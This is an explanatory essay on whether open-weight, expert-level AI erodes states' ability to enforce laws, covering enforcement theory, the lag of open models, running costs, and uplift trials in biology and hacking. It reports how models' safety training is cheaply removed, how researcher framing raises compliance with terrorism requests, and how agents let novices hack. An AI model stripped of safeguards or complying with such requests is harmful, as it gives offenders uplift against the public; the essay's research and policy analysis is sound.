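# How the spread of expert-level AI to individuals affects the state's power to enforce its laws

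## What a state needs to enforce its laws

Enforcement capacity is a state's practical ability to detect, identify, reach and sanction people who break its rules. It is one part of state capacity, a government's ability to do what it sets out to do, which political scientists often gauge by how well the government collects taxes, keeps order and provides public services. No state has enough police, courts and tax officials to punish every breach of its laws. States cope partly because most people comply unprompted, and partly because serious harm and serious evasion are difficult to carry out. A large fraud, a break-in to a company's network or a scheme to hide income across several countries has usually required specialists, who are scarce and expensive.

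AI models that anyone can download and run may let one person do what once took a team of specialists. Which parts of law enforcement, taxation and deterrence would then stop working depends on how each part works. It also depends on what counts as a state losing the power to enforce its laws, since many strong states have lived with crime and tax evasion.

### Weber's monopoly on force

Discussions of state power usually start from a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber, *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber defined the modern state as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its own territory. He chose a definition based on the state's means, force, because he thought no list of aims could define it.

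Weber's definition concerns the right to license force, so other people and institutions may also use it, but only as far as the state permits. A security guard and a householder who fights off a burglar both act within limits the law sets. A burglar neither has nor claims permission to use force, and stealing more often does not make him a rival authority, so even a steep rise in crime does not by itself end the state's monopoly. By contrast, Weber recalls in *Politics as a Vocation* that kin groups and many other institutions in earlier societies used force as something quite normal.

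The key word is "successfully", which can be read as a matter of degree. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that a person can carry out their will despite resistance. He also treated legitimacy as the probability that people will hold the appropriate attitudes and act on them. On this reading, a state can become less successful in one district, or over one kind of conduct, and still succeed elsewhere.

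Weber also wrote that force is not the state's normal or only means. People obey out of habit or self-interest, or because they accept the authority behind the order. Officials need to catch and compel only those who don't obey, so the number of such people matters as much as the size of the police force.

### Power to decide and power to carry out

A government may have the right to issue an order but no means of enforcing it far from the capital. *The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), addresses this gap by distinguishing two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have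 it done, provided the person is at hand. Many emperors had great despotic power but little infrastructural power. Leaders of modern democracies cannot order executions at will, but their states can tax income at source, call up records on nearly everybody and enforce a decision within the day almost anywhere. According to Mann, no state before about 1850 could assess and tax people's income and wealth in this way.

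The two kinds of power vary independently, which gives four types of state. Mann offers the historical cases as rough fits.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Akkad, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

A state's capacity to enforce its laws is mostly infrastructural. A state that lost this capacity could still punish offenders savagely, but it would catch few of them. Soldiers cannot make up for the loss. Mann observes that troops can control everyday life only close to where they are and along their lines of communication. Further out, an army can demand tribute and outward submission, and threaten to come back.

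Mann also describes how techniques of power spread between the state and the rest of society. Writing began in Mesopotamia largely inside the state, where temple scribes used it to record possessions and debts. By around the start of the first millennium BC, traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Phoenicians had become the main pioneers of simpler scripts, and their power came to rival that of the empires. Statistics likewise spread from governments to corporations. Techniques have also spread in the other direction. The Soviet state's methods of accounting and surveillance resembled ones that Western capitalist firms had pioneered. Mann concludes that virtually no technique of power belongs inherently to the state or to society. He distinguishes the state by its organisation of a whole territory from one centre.

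This is a reason to doubt the more alarmed predictions about AI. If a state's strength never depended on having exclusive techniques, the spread of one more technique does not remove the basis of that strength. But literacy took many centuries to spread beyond scribes, while a published AI model can spread worldwide within hours. Mann's cases provide little evidence about whether institutions can adjust that quickly.

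### The four steps of enforcement

To enforce any law, whether with a parking fine or a murder conviction, the state must notice the offence, identify the person responsible, reach that person or their property, and impose a sanction. The order can vary, since a tax inspector often knows the taxpayer long before finding the offence.

Each step works only on the cases that got through the steps before it, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the authorities notice half of all frauds, identify the culprit in 60 per cent of those, reach 80 per cent of the people they identify and sanction 90 per cent of the people they reach. The chance that a fraud ends in a sanction is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22 per cent. If identification drops to 30 per cent and nothing else changes, that chance falls to about 11 per cent.

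Better detection can achieve little if the state does not act on what it finds. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of a government's fraud-detection system. Inspectors confirmed that firms the model had flagged as fraudulent did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

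A state can usually notice an offence only if somebody has already made a record. Bullock and colleagues call this legibility, a term they take from the political scientist James C. Scott. They write that governments can regulate only what they can measure, so governments keep registers of births and deaths and require firms to report their finances. The move from cash to electronic payment made economic activity far more legible and helped suppress grey and black markets in countries such as India. Cryptocurrency then created new ways to launder money, even though Bitcoin's transaction ledger is public.

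A hypothetical but ordinary bank fraud shows who does the work of enforcing the law. A caller posing as a bank's security officer persuades a retired teacher to move her savings to another account.

A police patrol could not notice this, so the police depend on the teacher to report it or on her bank's software to flag a payment that is unusual for her. To identify the caller, detectives ask the bank that received the money for the account holder's name and identity documents, and the telephone company for any subscriber details it may have. The receiving bank can also freeze whatever is left in the account, perhaps before there is a suspect. Only an arrest requires officers to be physically present, and it is possible only if the caller lives in the country or in one that cooperates. A court then sentences the offender, and if it orders compensation, an employer may deduct the money from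 the offender's wages.

Private firms do most of the work of noticing offences and identifying offenders, and a fair share of the other work of enforcement. These banks, employers, platforms, telecom companies and AI providers are intermediaries, meaning that people act through them and the state gets information or compliance from them. Much of what Mann calls infrastructural power is the state's hold over these intermediaries, so enforcement is vulnerable wherever people can act without them. The same hold limits how much expertise can help an offender, since even a highly skilled fraudster needs somewhere to receive the money.

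The teacher's bank also relies on few people making such calls. Most people don't want to, and some don't have the skill. A city of a million adults might have 1,000 who would commit a serious fraud if they could, but only 10 of them who are able to. If software gives half of the 1,000 the ability, the city has 500 capable fraudsters, even though the number of people willing to commit fraud hasn't changed.

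That calculation is crude because it treats skill as the only barrier to crime. An offender also needs nerve and a way to spend the proceeds, and some of the people AI newly enables would be giving up cruder crimes they already commit. The calculation still shows why most people's decency is less reassuring than it seems. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, accepts that most people are not sociopaths and expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare. It adds that a small minority can still cause the rules to change for everyone, as 19 hijackers did for air travel in 2001.

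### Downloadable models and near-expert capability

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its machines. The developer can refuse a request, keep a log, close an account or fix a fault for every user at once, which makes it another intermediary like those in the bank fraud example. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and people run the model on their own or rented computers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can then alter the model, that its safeguards (trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harm) are easier to remove,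 and that outsiders have more trouble seeing how it is used. The same features also have legitimate uses. A clinic can adapt a model for medical notes without sending patients' data to another company, and researchers with little money can study systems they could not afford to train.

"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source", which usually implies that the developer has also released the code and training data on permissive terms. The weights are what matter for enforcement, because they are enough to run and modify the model.

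A developer cannot reverse the publication of an AI model. Hosting sites can take the files down at the developer's request, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but people who kept private copies can post them elsewhere, and nobody has to install a corrected version. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish a model but argues that governments can still act at the right chokepoints, meaning scarce inputs or services that an activity cannot do without. Computing power is an obvious candidate because the largest models need costly processors, and a user who rents them from a cloud company is again dealing with an intermediary.

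These concerns depend on how capable downloadable models are, and they now trail the best closed models by months rather than years, so a high standard is relevant. Bullock and colleagues call a system "Expert" if it does at least as well as a skilled adult at the 90th percentile on many kinds of cognitive task. Such a system matches or beats about nine in ten people who already have the skill. Near-expert capability means work that comes close to that standard on a particular task. A model may reach that level in one task and fail at an easier one, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged". The standard covers only cognitive tasks, so a model that meets it can draft, plan, program and advise, but does not come with premises, materials or a bank account.

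### Telling erosion from ordinary crime

Some expect widely available expertise to weaken the state, because offenders adopt new tools at once while public bodies take years. In the default scenario of the third part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan*, slower governments fragment or retreat to a few core functions. Others expect states to adapt, and perhaps become too strong, because the same technology makes it easier to watch people and check records. Bullock and colleagues take both dangers seriously and call them the "absent" and the "despotic" Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's image of the all-powerful state. Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, Bullock argues that the danger of a hollowed-out state depends on whether advanced tools spread faster among private and criminal users than within government.

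Each outcome can also lead to the other. A government frightened by a few successful attacks may build surveillance it had previously done without, which is roughly what *AI and Leviathan* describes in the United States after 2001. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the threat to the state comes from autonomous AI itself and from the companies that supply it to government departments, and rejects the popular idea that the danger lies in AI reaching the wrong hands, such as those of bad states.

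Crime statistics alone are not enough to determine which of these views is right. If frauds and the number of people punished for fraud both double, the state has a bigger problem, but its power to enforce the law is unchanged. That power has eroded if frauds double while punishments stay level, because each offender's risk of punishment has halved. Measuring this erosion requires surveys of victims as well as police records, because people who expect nothing from the police stop reporting crimes.

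Tax compliance, the share of legally owed tax that people pay, is a second measure of how well a state enforces its laws, and it doesn't depend on victims' reports. Total revenue is a misleading measure because it also falls in a recession or after a tax cut.

The test closest to Weber's definition is whether private groups use force that the state cannot suppress. The police still constrain a gang that hides from them. The Sicilian Mafia went further and sold protection in places where the state had never fully established control over violence. Regardless of the burglary rate, a group that openly collects payments, settles disputes and keeps the police out has taken over part of the state's work.

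These measures can change independently. For example, online fraud could become almost impossible to punish in a country where only the state licenses the use of force. The risk of punishment could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as cuts to police budgets. Comparing offences that AI makes much easier, such as telephone fraud, with offences where it helps very little, such as burglary, can help identify the cause. If the risk of punishment falls by a similar amount for both, the cause is probably something other than AI.

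## How expert-level AI reaches private hands

A new AI ability usually appears first in a closed model from one of a few large laboratories. Individuals can run a model with that ability themselves only after a rival reproduces it and publishes the weights. Most have to wait longer, until such a model runs on hardware they can afford.

In 2026, AI's ability to find and exploit software faults with little human help went through most of these stages. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with this ability, and gave access only to selected defenders of important software so that they could repair faults before attackers had similar tools. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same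 kind and weak safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evaluators also place GLM-5.3 near the closed models of that April.

### From a closed model to a home computer

Once a closed model is on sale, rivals know what is possible and can start to imitate it. They read published research and hire people who have worked on similar systems. They can also use distillation, in which a rival sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, and it spares the rival some of the trial and error that went into producing good answers. The rival still needs computing power and a fairly capable model to train.

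A closed developer can shut down accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk, but it cannot hide the answers from customers who pay for them. Keeping a model off general sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can delay distillation.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights may keep them private at first. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then sold wider access, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

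The largest published models are far too big for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. To make models that fit, developers train smaller ones, sometimes by distillation from their own larger models, and store each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points to the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which included small models and compressed versions meant for people's own machines. Because such models run outside the cloud, cloud companies cannot monitor their use.

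### How far behind downloadable models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general index of model ability. The lag is the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as the open model. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Other flagship open models since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

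Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the gap at six to seven months. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had compared models on an index of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, then the best open model, scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 with 157 in March and GPT-5.5 with 162 in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some scores come from only a few tests, so differences of two or three points mean little.

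Timing explains part of the difference between the lags of three months and six or seven months. Lee and Barry made their comparison before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and about two months after GLM-5.3 came out, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). GLM-5.3 was roughly four months behind when it was released.

The subject of the tests seems to matter more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that led Raschka's ranking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found it about level with a closed model from June on three simulated computer networks. At release, then, it was about two months behind on the general index and about five months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's figures also suggest this, with an average lag of four months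 on its general index between January and May 2026. One likely cause is that closed models improved unusually sharply at cybersecurity in April, and open models then had to catch up.

The gap also tends to be larger on longer tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI reported in July 2026 that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short exercises that each test a particular skill, and nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer long exercises, but the long exercises are closer to what someone would need to complete a whole job.

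The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes without meaning to. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A well-known public index may therefore understate an open model's lag.

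All these measurements compare open models with closed models that outsiders can use or test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag may be longer by an unknown amount.

The lag is longer still for home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best available anywhere 6 to 12 months before. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman expected a model as good as GLM-5.2 to run on such a card in about 18 months, or late 2027, a forecast he calls conservative. GLM-5.2 was some four months behind the closed models, so the total lag would be nearly two years. One to two years seems a safer working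 estimate than six months.

### What it costs to run a model

Running the best open models privately is expensive. In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, George Balston estimated the cost of the eight data-centre processors needed to run a leading open model from July 2026. The table compares his prices for buying and renting the processors with Epoch AI's price for a gaming card and AISI's price for a long job at the developers' list prices.

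| Way of running an open model | Cost | Models available | Who handles the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own server | £220,000–260,000 | The largest | The owner |
| Rented server | £31,000–34,000 a month | The largest | The user, on a cloud company's machine |
| Gaming card at home | Under $2,500 for the card | Small ones | The owner |
| Hosting company, paid by use | About $1 to $46 for a long job | The largest | The hosting company |

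Buying the server costs as much as renting it for seven or eight months, before electricity and staff. Buying makes sense for a company, or for a criminal group that expects to use the model constantly. An individual is more likely to rent for a short time. At the monthly rate, a day would cost a little over £1,000. Some people could afford that for a single project, but they would also need to know how to set up the server.

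Most individuals who want to use a large open model will go to a hosting company, which runs the model and charges for the text it processes. AISI gives prices for attempts at an exercise on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models AISI tested alongside them. These prices are for an attempt, whether or not the model finishes, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through.

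Such prices fall quickly. Gomes cites a Stanford University estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* for 8 October that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology.

For now, an individual can use a leading open model through a hosting company or run a weaker one privately at home. Using a leading model privately takes either a few hundred thousand pounds or a rented server and the skill to run it. Police could ask a hosting company for any records it keeps, but when a model runs at home there is no intermediary to ask.

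### Safeguards after publication

A model's training to refuse certain requests is the only one of its developer's safeguards that is stored in the weights and copied with them. The filters that check requests and answers are separate software, and someone who downloads the model doesn't have to install them.

Removing a model's refusals can be very cheap. RUSI reports that Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, removed the safety training from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes for under a dollar. A larger version took well under an hour. Those models date from 2024, and altering the largest models of 2026 takes much more computing power and skill. But Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

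Many people already share such models. In May 2026 the US broadcaster NPR reported that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Michigan Public). The figure covers only one technique and one site, and it doesn't show how many people use the models or how capable they are. Some users are security researchers, and police may use such models to simulate attacks.

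Some open models hardly need altering because they refuse few requests to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI's testers also met few refusals from recent open models.

People can undo the safety training of closed models too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents, through a service that let customers adapt the model. OpenAI could restrict that service afterwards, whereas Meta has no such control over copies of Llama 3.

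Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable protection, because nobody can restore knowledge that the model never had. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the strongest defences available for open models. However, a model may still be able to use dangerous information that a user supplies.

Hosting companies could restore some protection by filtering, because every request passes through their machines. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five prominent hosts: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI. None described a mandatory filter covering every request and answer. Hosts that offered filters generally let customers adjust them, call them separately or add them to their own applications. The review did not test what the companies do in practice, so it could have missed undisclosed screening. But several hosts sell access to the same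 models, so a customer turned away by one can try another.

### Access is not the same as effective use

A person needs more than a model to carry out a difficult project. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes people who might misuse a model by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A good model can make up for some missing skill and knowledge, but it does much less for someone with no colleagues, no premises and little free time.

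Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, because running and adapting those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Z.ai has an interest in that conclusion, since it publishes such models. The argument holds for people who run the model themselves, but customers of a hosting company need neither the equipment nor the expertise to run it.

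The performance of models at ordinary work is better evidence for caution. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that none reliably met Epoch AI's standards, and that open models struggled even when the task was well defined. Each model had a single attempt and no human help. A user who can recognise mistakes and try again might get better results.

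*The Epoch Brief* for 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test on a narrower problem, in which the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, a price many individuals could afford. But professional researchers set up the test, so the result doesn't show how an amateur with the same budget would have done. Finding out how much AI adds to an amateur's abilities requires experiments with amateurs.

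Recorded crime is limited evidence of how much criminals use open models. RUSI says that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. Perhaps criminals find them better and easier to use. But much of the documentation comes from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see what their own customers do. No company can see what happens on a home computer, so heavy criminal use of open models could go unrecorded for some time.

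### Could the lag widen?

Trend lines are a poor guide to the lag. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended a popular chart and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

Most of the leading open models come from China, where a shortage of chips could slow their development. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. US export controls are meant to preserve that advantage, but Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Distillation also lets a developer make some progress with less computing power. Despite the imbalance, AISI measured open models' lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for those released between January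 and September 2025.

Chinese companies might also decide to keep their best models closed. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model. He also thinks closed laboratories could pull ahead by training on feedback from their users. A company gets little of that feedback from people who run its model on their own computers.

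Even then, some open models would keep coming from elsewhere. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's measure. If only American companies had published their weights, the lag that day would have been about six months instead of three.

A longer lag between closed and open models would give defenders more time to prepare for each new ability. It would not affect the models people have already downloaded, and open models keep improving even when the lag is steady. AISI found in December that the gap in cybersecurity had stayed about the same since July, while the best open model had become considerably more capable.

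## How much AI adds to an amateur's ability to do harm

Uplift is how much more successful a person is at a task with AI's help than they would be using other tools. An amateur without AI still has search engines, textbooks and video lessons, so a model that only repeats what a patient person could find online in an afternoon adds little beyond saving that time.

Researchers measure how much AI helps amateurs by comparing groups, because someone who has done a task once is no longer new to it. The usual method is a randomised controlled trial, according to Signature Science (2026), a US company that designs such experiments. Researchers recruit people who lack the relevant skill and randomly assign them to use either AI and the web or the web alone. Both groups attempt the same realistic task, and ideally the graders don't know who had AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose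 to use AI may be more able or more motivated than those who don't.

Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with AI, and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Readers need both figures, because a fivefold uplift from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 still leaves almost everyone failing.

### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to the model, with no amateur involved. Open-weight models now do very well on such tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the US company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open models on 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The models scored between 48 and 61 per cent, and a score of 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

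But specialists wrote those questions, in technical language and with the relevant details included. An amateur has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the advice. Reflection AI cautions that a similar test of biological knowledge doesn't establish whether a model improves a user's performance in an experiment. Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November 2026 that use raw and often ambiguous laboratory data, but these also test the model without a novice using it.

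The choice of comparison can also hide uplift. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. It also ran a small trial of 20 people who worked on plans with either Beam or Kimi K3. Comparing those two models helps decide whether one more release matters, but it can't show how much either adds to a web search. Each model in a long series could pass such a test by being only slightly better than the last, while their total advantage over the web became large.

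### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts biology laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the web. The models were all closed and ran without their safety filters.

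The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks. The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

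The secondary results slightly favour AI. Cell growing succeeded for 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and statistically significant. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. Across four of the trial's tasks, a larger share of AI users completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

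After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the web group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect of those models on novices, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

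The trial's most serious limit is the age of the models it tested. Four new leading models came out while it was running, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and proposes a round of such trials every six months to check conclusions drawn from benchmarks. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. METR accepts that this assumption fails for irreversible releases, which include publishing a model's weights.

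*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what went wrong. It looks closely at one step in the DNA task that takes no manual skill, choosing the right pieces from a set. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

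But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, about twice the rate implied by the original count. The other participants might have failed at the lab work anyway, so 41 per cent is an upper estimate. Still, bad advice from the models seems to explain part of the failure.

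Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift, but in November 2026 they still described such a trial as future work.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people overrate the protection that lack of practice gives. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down, such as a feel for delicate equipment. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. As evidence they mention the 7,500 students who enter an annual contest in engineering biological systems. Those students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so they are weak evidence about someone working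 alone and in secret. Hong's trial supports the argument better, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, many more than the researchers had expected. However, few got much further.

### Planning and analysis

AI helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did.

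This study and the laboratory trial used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why one found a fourfold advantage and the other found no clear advantage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, and the two results fit that view.

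The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Some participants evidently failed to get the best answers out of a model, or rejected good ones. Uplift could therefore grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same. Safeguards did little to slow participants down, since 89.6 per cent of them reported little difficulty in getting the sensitive information they needed.

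Government tests also suggest that AI makes amateurs more capable. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as well as the internet. AISI also found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The second finding alone doesn't show that the model helped, because that depends on how many novices would have succeeded without it.

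AI also helps people who already have skills. In a 2026 Anthropic trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning exercises, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable. If trained people gain at least as much as amateurs, AI may first increase what a few specialists can do, and only later let more people do it.

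### Hacking, with a chatbot and with an agent

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial for hacking, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial. Its 157 participants had several levels of skill, and half of them had AI. They attempted exercises in network operations, breaking into operating systems and finding faults in software. A follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants in the first trial generally struggled even with AI, the improvement from AI was not statistically significant, and almost nobody succeeded at the harder exercises.

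The follow-up reached a very different conclusion about newer systems. It compared people with AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out a long series of steps on their own. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that, by April 2026, AI had made offensive hacking much more accessible than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise.

A novice using a chatbot has to carry out each step and can ruin good advice by making mistakes. An agent carries out the steps itself and corrects many of its own errors. If an agent can do a whole job alone, its benchmark score comes close to what an amateur could achieve by starting it, so the benchmark measures uplift better than usual. The amateur must still choose a target, set up the agent and deal with the aftermath. A trial that gave novices agents from 2026 would measure how much those tasks still hold people back.

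Smaller pieces of evidence fit this account. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes an engineer with no hacking experience who used an agent framework to solve four of five challenges from a hacking contest. Most of the human comparison teams had also failed the fifth. The study covers only one person, who was technically trained, and has no control group. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models alone could complete half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024.

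### Will a model answer a terrorist?

All these trials measure what people can do with a model's help. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works with technology companies to counter terrorist use of the internet, has measured whether models give that help. In the 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, it put requests for help with terrorist activity to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the group had identified. Some stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose and some claimed to come from a researcher. Each model had one chance to answer each request, with no follow-up.

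The group graded nearly 2,500 answers, recording whether the model refused and comparing the content with what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary search. Models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent, they answered but included a warning that the request was dangerous.

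Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user stated a harmful aim, and with 42 per cent of the same requests when the user appeared to be a researcher. Real researchers ask such questions, so a developer can't simply refuse them all.

The safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, so whether a model was open or closed did not determine its rank. Third parties had removed the safety training from two other open models, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

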